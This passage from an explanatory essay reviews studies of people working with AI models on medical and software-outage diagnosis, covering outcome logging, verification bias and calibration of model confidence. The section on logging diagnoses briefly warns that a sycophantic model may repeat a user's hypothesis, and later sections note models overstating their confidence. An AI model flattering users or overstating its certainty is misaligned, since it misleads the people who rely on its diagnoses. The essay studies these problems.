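| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
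| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The figures fit this explanation. If the errors were independent, at least one party would have been right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews, so there was plenty of room for the pair to outperform either alone. But people who were barely better than chance at spotting fakes had little basis for overruling the AI. An engineer may likewise improve a model's diagnosis in the part of the system she maintains and make it worse elsewhere.

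He, Li and colleagues (2025) report enough detail in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* to check the condition for synergy directly. They ran two experiments with medical students at a large hospital in China, using an image classifier (not a language model) that reads lung scans. In the first experiment, 336 students learned from ten example cases and then judged whether the growths in 30 scans were cancerous. The classifier alone was right on 25 of the 30.

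| AI's findings shown | Student's accuracy | Rejected right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | – | – |
| In training only | 71% | – | – |
| During the 30 scans only | 75% | 23% | 67% |
| In both | 81% | 16% | 65% |

Because each scan had only two possible answers, a student who rejected wrong advice was always right. The average student with AI in both phases rejected about 3.3 of the program's five wrong answers but also 4 of its correct ones, and so got 24.3 scans right, slightly fewer than the program's 25. Students who first used the program during the 30 scans rejected about as many wrong answers but nearly 6 correct ones. Training with the AI therefore helped by making students less likely to reject good advice, without making them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. Five mistakes is a small sample, however, and some may have been easy for a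 person to spot.

The kinds of mistakes also changed, which accuracy alone does not show. Students who had the AI only during the scans raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it, but missed more cancers. Only the group with AI in both phases had fewer false alarms and fewer missed cancers.

The second experiment tested what students had learned from the AI by having all 240 judge the last 15 scans without it. Those who had never seen the AI's findings were right 78% of the time, and those who had used the AI on the previous 15 scans were right 88%. Using the AI seems to have taught them something, at least over a single session, but they were complete beginners and had the most to learn.

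It is less certain whether feedback on outcomes can teach people when to follow an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but people received no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

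These comparisons are between experiments with different tasks, and none of the experiments randomly assigned some people to get feedback. Feedback may have been more common in tasks that suit people. Still, the typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, and people are unlikely to have learned when to follow the model under those conditions.

### Pooling answers without discussion

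A formula can combine the two opinions without anyone having to decide whom to follow. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform, where physicians had entered more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed diagnoses for the same cases. None of the people or models saw anyone else's list. For each list, a diagnosis earned:

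score = weight of the source / position on the list

The program then added up each diagnosis's scores from all the lists, giving more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

Suppose the shop's engineer has a weight of 1 and the model 1.5. The model lists exhausted connections first and the slow query second, while the engineer lists only the slow query. Exhausted connections score 1.5 and the slow query scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so her opinion moves the slow query, which the model had ranked too low, into first place. If she had instead named a cause missing from the model's list, it would have scored 1 and come second. A second engineer naming the same cause would have put it first.

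In Zöller and colleagues' data, each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. When that happened, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding a single physician's list therefore improved every model, even though the average physician was less accurate than four of the five. This synergy arose because physicians and models made different errors. The models tended to repeat one another's mistakes, so adding a second model brought in less variety than adding a physician.

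The gain may be smaller in ordinary practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best of them gained the least from an added physician. No one used the combined list to make a decision, so a physician who read it might still anchor on the first entry.

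The lung-scan experiments give a similar result for groups. He and colleagues simulated committees by drawing three students at random and taking the majority's answer. Among students with AI in both phases, these committees were right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the average student and 83% for the program alone. Each student rejected some of the program's correct answers, but often not the same ones, so the other two could outvote a student who was wrong.

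Committees gain less when their members make the same mistakes. He and colleagues compared the accuracy of each group's committees with what three equally accurate people would achieve if their errors were independent. The committees fell short by 6 points among students who never saw the AI, 2 points among those who used it while reading the scans, and 7 points among those who saw it only in training. Students in the last group had become slightly more accurate individually, but their errors had apparently also become a little more alike.

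In 2025 Lam and colleagues used 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital to test whether physicians and models diagnose better after reading each other's lists of diagnoses. Resident physicians wrote their own lists and then read one from o1, the strongest of five models on these cases, and their revised lists were more accurate. The models also improved after reading several physicians' lists combined, but a single physician's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. This pattern would be expected if individual physicians' mistakes partly cancel out. The residents' gain is measured against their own earlier lists, so it is evidence of augmentation, and some of it may come from taking a second look.

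### Where members of the public lost the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom, unlike doctors, did not know which facts a diagnosis needs. In autumn 2024, each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the web. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

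The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of participants who used a model, even though the models named at least one relevant condition in most cases. Both groups chose the right course of action roughly 43% of the time.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned it in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
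| Participant named it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models lost about 26 points because of what people told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's opening message left out important symptoms. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the range of the model's answers.

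Participants dropped an even larger share of the answers after the model had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions hardly better than chance. They had no information about whose judgment to follow. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

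Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Studies that use a model in place of a patient or a machine's owner, including several on choosing questions, may therefore overestimate how well a system will work with people.

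The three models are now old, but in April 2026 a co-author of the study argued in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that research on newer models suggests the same problems remain. That is plausible for the second loss, since a model's medical knowledge doesn't help a person choose among its suggestions. A model that asked better questions could reduce the first loss, and one that ended with a single clear recommendation might reduce both.

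### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model during real consultations. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda's earlier software gave reminders based on fixed rules, which worked poorly across the variety of patients. The newer tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes in the background. It shows a green light if all seems well, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one.

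Penda and OpenAI studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also spent a median of 16.4 minutes with each patient, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without the tool, and the extra time may explain some of the improvement. At first they ignored more than 35% of the most serious warnings, and Penda's managers had to track these and coach the clinicians. Two patients died during the study, and reviewers thought heeding the tool's warnings might have prevented both deaths.

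*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later trial of patient outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients without a doctor present, to work with or without the tool. They treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged that the officers with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). But the trial did not find a significant difference in treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

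Better diagnosis may still have made a difference to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and a co-author told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful effect would take about 139,000 people. The benefit might also be smaller in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

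One of the officers, Vyonne Njeri, described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she wouldn't have thought to listen to his heart without the alert, and the model couldn't do so itself. A comparison of two finished diagnoses would miss this kind of synergy, though a single story can't show how often it happens.

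### What changes as models improve

A better model usually makes the pair more accurate, but it also makes synergy harder to achieve. The earlier engineer who picks with some skill is an example. Alone, she is right 70% of the time. When she is right and the model disagrees, she keeps her answer 10 times out of 14. When the model is right and she disagrees, she wrongly rejects its answer a quarter of the time. The table shows the results for 100 incidents if she behaves the same way with more accurate models.

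| Model alone | Her right answers kept | Model's right answers rejected | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 6 | 84 |
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 7 | 90 |

When the model is more than about 87% accurate, the pair does worse than the model alone, though still far better than she would alone. To improve on the 95% accurate model, she would have to reject fewer than 9% of the right answers she disagrees with. She could do that only by overruling the model rarely and for a specific reason.

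Most of the trials used models weaker than current ones, so they probably overstate how often a person can correct a current model on a written case. But written cases also make the model look more capable than it is, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. During an outage, a model can realistically work alone only if it can gather the evidence itself. ARGUS could do so for most of its incidents, but it still needed an engineer who could check Amazon's cloud for the incident that began with a clean-up policy there.

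As models improve, the person may therefore contribute more by supplying evidence and running tests than by offering a rival diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the person and the model only the parts of a task that each does better. In the shop, the model could read the logs and list possible causes, while the engineer reported anything missing from the logs and decided which tests were safe. Only three of the experiments they analysed divided the work in advance like this. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the range, from −0.42 to 0.87, included losses as well as gains.

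## Recording diagnoses and their outcomes

To decide which parts of a diagnosis to leave to the model, the engineer needs to know how well she and the model each perform them. Her memory is unreliable, because one spectacular mistake is easier to remember than ten routine successes. An outcome log is more reliable, but it can also mislead her if she writes entries late, accepts weak evidence of the cause, or checks only some of the cases.

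### One entry

Suppose that in the shop's outage she first suspected the slow query. A full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Her hypothesis before seeing the model's | Slow query, 45% | 13:50 |
| Model | Name, exact version, and the files it received | 13:52 |
| Did it know her suspicion? | No | 13:52 |
| Model's ranked list | Connections exhausted 50%, slow query 25%, payment provider 15%, not on the list 10% | 13:52 |
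| Test and result | Previous release restored on server 4 only. Errors fell there and nowhere else | 14:15 |
| Decision | Accepted the model's first hypothesis, now at 90%. Reversed the release everywhere | 14:18 |
| Final cause | The new release leaves a connection open whenever a card is declined | Next day |
| How established | A colleague reproduced the fault on a spare copy and removed it with a one-line change | Next day |

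The clinician records her own hypothesis first because she can't reliably recall it once she has read the model's list of diagnoses. She records the model's version because providers replace their models, and an old model's results are weak evidence about its successor. She also notes whether the model knew her hypothesis, because a sycophantic model may simply have repeated it.

She has to write down the forecasts before anyone knows the answer. After learning that the release leaked connections, she could easily remember her 45% on the slow query as "I thought it was something in the database". If she asks a model for its hypotheses after pasting in a ticket that mentions the fix, it can take the answer from the ticket. Late entries would also let her choose which incidents to log, so she should open each entry when the alert arrives.

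A forecast also has to be specific enough that the outcome could show it was wrong. "Something in the database" would be right whether the cause was exhausted connections or a slow query. People can still disagree about whether a specific hypothesis matches the outcome, as the two engineers who judged the truck incidents did even though they knew what the repair was. It helps to record in advance what finding would make each hypothesis correct.

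### How sure the final cause is

The last field of the entry matters because "cause found" can mean very different things. Four grades cover most incidents.

| Grade | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced and removed | Engineers can trigger the fault at will, and it stops when they remove only the suspected cause | Strong evidence for that cause |
| Fix followed by recovery | Someone changed something and the symptoms stopped | Every cause that the change would have removed |
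| Gone by itself | The symptoms stopped before anyone acted | Little, though it favours causes that come and go |
| Unresolved | The fault continues, or the investigation ended without an answer | Nothing yet |

Even the top grade leaves some doubt, because reproducing a fault on a spare copy proves that the cause can produce the symptoms, not that it did so during the outage. The engineer should also check that the measurements taken then fit that cause, for example that the number of open connections climbed after each declined card.

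The second grade is the easiest to overrate. If she had reversed the release on every server at once, that would also have fixed a slow query introduced by the same release. Using the earlier estimates, a recovery would then have raised the probability of exhausted connections from 50% to only 64%, with the slow query at 32%. Logging exhausted connections as confirmed would be wrong in more than a third of such incidents. The single-server test, which left the other servers for comparison, raised that probability to 90%.

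A full reversal doesn't allow such a comparison, because she can't see what would have happened without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on the data used to train and judge decision-making software, describes this as a general problem with outcomes that depend on a decision.

Cases in the two lowest grades shouldn't count as right or wrong for anyone. But she should report how many there are, because if she leaves them out without saying so, the model's record will cover only faults that somebody solved.

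### When the model's answer becomes the official one

The model's hypothesis can also end up in the field used to check it. Suppose that engineers establish the cause in 70 of 100 incidents, and the model's first hypothesis is right in 42 of those 70, or 60%. In the other 30 incidents, nobody finds the cause, and whoever closes the ticket copies the model's hypothesis into the field. The log will then show the model as right in 72 of 100 incidents, including 30 in which its hypothesis was compared only with a copy of itself.

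The model's diagnosis can influence a colleague who doesn't copy it. A colleague who knows that the model attributed the fault to the connections may look there first, find something that fits, and stop looking. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to calibrating trust. Calibration assumes that somebody can tell whether the AI was correct, but an AI can change its user's beliefs and so change the standard by which the user judges it. The objection is strongest for decisions with no clear right answer. A software fault usually has one, so the team can keep the standard independent of the model by asking the person who establishes the cause to write it down before reading the model's list.

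Mixing grades of evidence can also distort the record. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes a study of a test that asks patients with an injured elbow to straighten it. The study's researchers planned X-rays for patients who failed the test but only a follow-up phone call for those who passed, and they treated the two checks as equivalent. However, 181 of the patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate what X-raying everyone would have found, the estimated chance that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

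The shop's log could go wrong in the same way if the engineer closes a case as soon as the model's fix seems to work but investigates thoroughly whenever she overrides the model. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of check, which the grades make possible.

### The cases nobody checks

Suppose the log holds 100 cases. The engineer accepted the model's first hypothesis in 60, and it was right in 48 of these, which makes the model look 80% accurate. In the other 40 she followed her own diagnosis, the symptoms went away, and nobody found out whether the model had been right.

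The 80% accuracy is real, but it covers only the cases where she already found the model convincing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same distinction for software trained on past decisions. The software learns how often something happens among the people a human expert selected, rather than among people in general.

Without more information, the model could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the 40 cases, so its overall accuracy could be anything from 48% to 88%. She therefore picks ten of the 40 at random and has a colleague establish the causes properly. The model was right in three of the ten.

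| | Cases | Model's first hypothesis right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 48 |
| Overridden and checked | 10 | 3 |
| Overridden, not checked | 30 | about 9 (estimated) |
| All | 100 | about 60 |

If the model was right in 30% of the unchecked cases, as it was in the ten checked ones, its overall accuracy is nearer 60% than 80%. The follow-up also reflects well on the engineer, since the model was right far more often when she accepted its answer than when she overrode it. The same follow-up can show whether her own diagnoses were right in the overridden cases, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

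A sample of ten cases leaves a lot of uncertainty. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 24 correct hypotheses among the 40, which puts the model's overall accuracy in these 100 cases between 52% and 72%. If she had checked 20 cases and found six right, the range would be 55% to 67%. But even the sample of ten rules out an overall accuracy of 80% with reasonable confidence.

She has to pick cases at random. If she checks only those where the fault came back, most will be cases where her own diagnosis was wrong and the model's had a better chance of being right. She should also make the choice soon after closing each ticket, while the logs still exist.

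### Verification bias

Medicine has long had this problem, which medical researchers call verification bias. Doctors are much more likely to order a biopsy after an abnormal scan than after a normal one, so they seldom discover the cancers that the scan missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with an imaginary screening programme of 500 people.

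| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each row to everyone in that row. With this correction, sensitivity falls to 57% (67 of about 117 cancers), while specificity, the share of healthy people the scan correctly clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

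The estimate for the shop's unchecked cases uses the same method. But the correction can be fragile when it depends on very few cases. If the biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also examined a real study of a cervical cancer test, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%. The estimate of the shop's overall accuracy would change less, by four points for one different result among the ten, because each checked case represents only four overridden ones.

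Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had this bias without their authors recognising it.

Begg and Greenes's method assumes that within each row, patients are chosen for biopsy at random. If doctors chose the people with normal scans who looked ill, the correction would overestimate the number of cancers among the others with normal scans. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, a more flexible method that fills in each missing result with several plausible values based on everything recorded about similar patients. But it can't account for something the doctor noticed and didn't record, and nobody can test from the data alone whether that happened.

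### Selective labels

Computer scientists use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where a person's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The main difficulty is unrecorded knowledge. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases him, and the judge may have seen things in the courtroom that the data don't contain.

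Their solution, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, since outcomes are known for more of that judge's cases. It removes those the model rates most likely to fail to return, until the share released is as low as a stricter judge's. Then it compares the failure rates of the two groups. This works only if the judges receive similar cases.

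A team of engineers who take incidents in turn could use the same kind of variation. If one engineer tests the model's first hypothesis in 90 of her 100 incidents, whether or not she believes it, her record will lack only ten outcomes, fewer than the records of colleagues who test it less often.

Researchers can also decide at random, for each case, whether the person sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this design in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that even with outcomes missing, researchers can calculate exactly how much better or worse people decide with the advice than without it. For the AI working alone, they can calculate only a range, which is wider the more often the AI would have approved something that people refused. The shop's range of 48%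 to 88% is wide for a similar reason.

The engineer has an advantage over the court because the shop's fault had a cause whatever she decided to do about it, and she can go back and look for it as long as the evidence survives. Nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned. Random follow-up also helps when her decisions depend on hunches she didn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure instead of a range only if outcomes are missing at random among similar cases and every kind of case has some chance of being checked. She can meet both conditions by randomly choosing which overridden cases to check.

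### Feedback to clinicians

Clinicians seldom get this kind of record. For *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 emergency clinicians at a hospital in Utah. The clinicians mostly learned what had happened to their patients by looking up the records themselves, out of curiosity. One said that feedback otherwise tended to come only when a patient returned after treatment had failed, which is another selective sample.

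The researchers built a tool, Dx-Connect, that compares each clinician's pneumonia diagnoses with the patients' chest images and discharge diagnoses. Among admitted patients whom the department had diagnosed with pneumonia, 65% had a chest image that supported the diagnosis, but only 26% were discharged with that diagnosis.

The 26% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the diagnoses were careless. The discharge diagnosis is an imperfect standard, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge, and emergency clinicians often treat for pneumonia in case it is the cause. One participant pointed out that the notes on a case said "possible pneumonia". If clinicians recorded probabilities, one who wrote 30% would not look wrong each time the patient had something else.

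Two randomised experiments in the Netherlands tested whether feedback helps people judge their own accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), 116 interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and then 10 more without feedback.

| Feedback on the first 20 | Accuracy on the last ten | Average confidence |
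|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Correct diagnosis with an explanation | 68% | 64% |

Feedback clearly made the interns more accurate. It also brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy, but mostly because their accuracy rose. Staal and colleagues measured calibration by how closely interns' confidence tracked their accuracy, not by the gap between the two, so interns who all overrated themselves by 20 points could still score perfectly. By that measure, feedback improved calibration on easy X-rays but not on difficult ones, though the test included only two difficult X-rays.

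Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, used harder cases. Sixty-nine trainee family doctors diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence in each diagnosis. Half saw the correct answer after each case. This didn't improve their calibration, and they became more underconfident about the diagnoses they got right. Seeing their mistakes may have made them more cautious overall without helping them tell their good diagnoses from their bad ones. A log that records only whether each diagnosis was right could have the same effect on the engineer, so there is reason to record the evidence and the competing hypotheses too.

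### Postmortems and JustDiag

After a serious outage, software teams usually write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what they will change. Postmortems are a good source for the cause the team eventually found, but they can't replace the log, because they mostly cover the worst incidents and people write them after the answer is known. They contain the original forecasts only if somebody saved them.

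A model can save much of that record as it works. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents investigate an outage and keep a shared record of the evidence, the rival hypotheses, any conflicts between them, and the next checks. The system breaks each hypothesis into testable claims, which the agents mark as supported, contradicted or undecided. A hypothesis's score is its total support minus its total contradiction, with more weight for important claims and confident verdicts. An investigation can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled.

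The researchers tested the system on 66 real incidents from a large data centre, using Gemini 3 Flash for the diagnoses and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They compared it with a version that lacked these controls.

| | JustDiag | Without the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score (0 to 100) | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score (0 to 100) | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Investigations completed | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

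Correctness makes up only 40% of the outcome score, so the score isn't an accuracy rate. The rest covers the use of evidence and the explanation's coherence and usefulness. Scores varied so much between incidents that some of the 6.7-point gain could be chance. The process score rewards the kind of record JustDiag is designed to produce, so an improvement there is less surprising. The judge compared the diagnoses with accounts by the data centre's engineers, which Bi and colleagues call "silver" references because many incidents have no fully observed cause.

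Bi and colleagues interpret the lower completion rate as a sign that JustDiag is better at leaving cases open when it should. The two incidents they describe in most detail don't support this. In one, JustDiag stalled although its leading hypothesis, a flood of connections that overwhelmed the application, largely matched the engineers' account. In the other, it marked the case resolved, recorded no conflicts and attributed the incident to the disks, whereas the engineers had attributed it to a burst of network traffic. The stalled diagnosis had a score of 67 and the resolved one 19, so the scores can't serve as probabilities either. Testing whether "resolved" indicates a correct diagnosis would require comparing the labels with well-established causes over many incidents.

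Still, the record is useful. In the stalled case, an engineer could see from it which two rival explanations remained and that one more test was needed to separate the leading hypothesis from its nearest rival. The version without the controls only gave the disks as the cause. The engineer would need to add her own forecast to the record and, later, the established cause.

### Burden, privacy and blame

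An engineer in the middle of an outage won't fill in eight fields. Software can record the model's list, its version, its input and the times, so she only has to type one hypothesis and one probability before the model's answer appears. Dx-Connect likewise takes its data from records the hospital already keeps. The follow-up takes more work because establishing a cause properly can take a day. If the team can't do that for every case, it can follow up a random sample of both accepted and overridden cases, which is better than checking whichever ones seem interesting.

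The log also collects sensitive material, since error messages can contain customers' names and addresses, and a medical version would contain diagnoses. Linking to the original logs avoids copying this material, but the link stops working when the company deletes old data. A short extract with the personal details removed is a reasonable compromise. The log also records how often a named engineer was wrong, so the team should agree on who can read it before anyone makes an entry.

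If managers use the record to rank people, they will probably ruin it. An engineer who expects blame can wait for the model's answer before writing her own, leave out the cases that embarrassed her, or record the payment provider as the cause because nobody on the team is responsible for it. Butler and colleagues warn that performance measures can discourage openness when organisations misuse them. One of their participants, comparing results with colleagues', wondered, "Am I the worst person in the world?" Doctors also worry about lawsuits, because malpractice claims commonly involve missed pneumonia.

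Many software teams try to keep their postmortems blameless, which means asking what made a mistake easy to make instead of who made it. The same rule would suit the log. An engineer who gave 45% to a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong has done nothing wrong, and the log is useful only if she is willing to record her confidence just as honestly next time.

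## Adjusting reliance from the record

Suppose the log now holds 25 incidents in which the model assigned its first hypothesis a 90% probability and somebody later established the cause. That hypothesis was correct in 15 of them. The engineer has to decide what to do the next time the model assigns 90%. The calculations below assume that the 25 are a fair sample, not just the incidents that somebody happened to investigate.

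### From 25 entries to an estimate

The obvious estimate of the model's accuracy is 15 out of 25, or 60%, but so few entries leave a lot of uncertainty. A Beta distribution describes it by giving a plausibility to every possible accuracy from 0 to 100%. If the engineer starts by treating all of these as equally likely (a uniform prior), her estimate is:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

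This gives 16/27, or 59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 77%. The stated 90% is well outside it.

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to the log. She can also start from a different belief. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a more general formula as a standard for how people should revise their view of an AI system:

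estimated accuracy = (S × starting estimate + right answers) / (S + all answers)

Here S is the weight of the starting estimate, measured in entries. If she had started from the 90% figure with S = 10, her estimate would now be (9 + 15) / 35, or 69%. The starting point still affects the estimate after 25 entries, but no reasonable choice would keep it at 90%.

### When to skip the test

Suppose a wrong fix would cost the shop 120 minutes, and a test that almost always exposes a wrong hypothesis takes 20. If p is the probability that the hypothesis is right, skipping the test costs an average of (1 − p) × 120 minutes. She should therefore skip it only if:

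p > 1 − (cost of the test / cost of a wrong fix)

Skipping the 20-minute test saves time on average only if the model's chance of being right is above 1 − 20/120, or about 83%. At the stated 90%, skipping would lose 12 minutes on average, so she should skip the test if that figure is accurate. At the 59% from the record, skipping would lose 49 minutes, so she should run it. She should run it even at 77%, the top of the interval, where skipping would lose about 28 minutes.

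The same record can justify a different decision when the times involved change. If she could reverse a wrong fix within 30 minutes, the threshold for skipping the test would drop to 33%, and she should try the fix straight away. A less reliable test would also lower the threshold, to 67% if it exposed only half of the wrong hypotheses.

### Scoring the model's figures

The Brier score measures how good a set of probabilities was:

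Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the hypothesis was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. At 90%, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33 over the 25 entries. Replacing every 90% with 60% lowers the average to 0.24. Saying 50% every time, which amounts to giving no estimate, would have scored 0.25, still better than the model's figures. But she chose 60% after seeing these outcomes, so the next 25 entries will be a fairer test.

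If a model gives every answer 60% confidence, a clinician can't tell from those numbers which answers to doubt, even if 60% of the answers are right. For this reason *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, measures both calibration and whether right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones.

A model that makes that distinction gets a better Brier score. Suppose a model had given 80% to 15 of the hypotheses, of which 12 were right, and 30% to the other ten, of which three were right. It would have the same 15 right answers and the same perfect calibration as the flat 60%, but its Brier score would be 0.18.

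### Splitting the record by type of case

If the model's figures don't separate good answers from bad, the type of case might. The engineer could divide the 25 entries by what the model blamed:

| Model's first hypothesis | Entries | Right | Raw accuracy | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Network | 10 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Outside service | 5 | 2 | 40% | 53% |

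Ten entries are too few to justify skipping the test whenever the model attributes the fault to the database, even though the raw figures favor doing so. The last column therefore moves each figure toward the overall 60%, using the general formula above with 60% as the starting estimate and S set to 10. The fewer entries a group has, the more the formula pulls its figure toward 60%. At the same success rate, the database estimate would pass the 83% threshold only after about 40 entries. The value of 10 for S is a guess, but with a larger log, a statistician could estimate it from how much the groups really differ.

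Breaking down an agent's record by incident type helps an engineer decide how much to rely on it only if she can recognise the type before she knows the cause. *Diviner* (2026) describes a root cause agent used on large-scale infrastructure. The agent identified the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. To show differences that these averages hide, the paper groups incidents by their titles and reviewed causes. These categories help developers find the agent's weak areas, but an engineer in the middle of an outage can't look up the right category because she doesn't yet know the cause.

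She should also choose a few types in advance. If the model were 60% accurate on every type and she tried ten types with five entries each, it would have a perfect record on at least one of them 55% of the time.

An average record also depends on the mix of cases. In the table, the model attributed 40% of incidents to the database. If that share rose to 80% and the raw accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise from 60% to 80% without any change in the model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about calibration: a model can be well calibrated on one mix of cases but not on another.

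*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carry their beliefs about an AI system from one type of task to the next, where a rational person would form a new belief for each. Carrying over some belief is sensible if skill at one task predicts skill at another, as the adjusted column assumes, and a log lets users check how strongly it does.

### Calibrating root causes from past incidents

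A large company can do this with thousands of incidents. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt using GPT-4, which is now mainly of historical interest. The models tested identified the right cause in 22% to 43% of a cloud company's incidents, and their wrong answers were plausible enough that engineers couldn't easily spot them.

The method worked in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read about 15 similar past incidents with their known causes, and judged several times whether they gave enough evidence to assess the new one.
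2. It rated the proposed cause against those incidents, again several times.
3. A program combined the two average scores and converted them into a confidence level, choosing the cut-offs that best matched how often the causes were right in 2,000 other incidents.

The researchers measured the result by expected calibration error. This groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The shop's 25 entries have an error of 0.30, the gap between 90% and 60%. For causes proposed by GPT-4, the results were:

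| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Rating of the cause, taken at face value | 0.261 |
| Rating of the cause, with fitted cut-offs | 0.157 |
| Both scores, taken at face value | 0.118 |
| Both scores, with fitted cut-offs | 0.082 |

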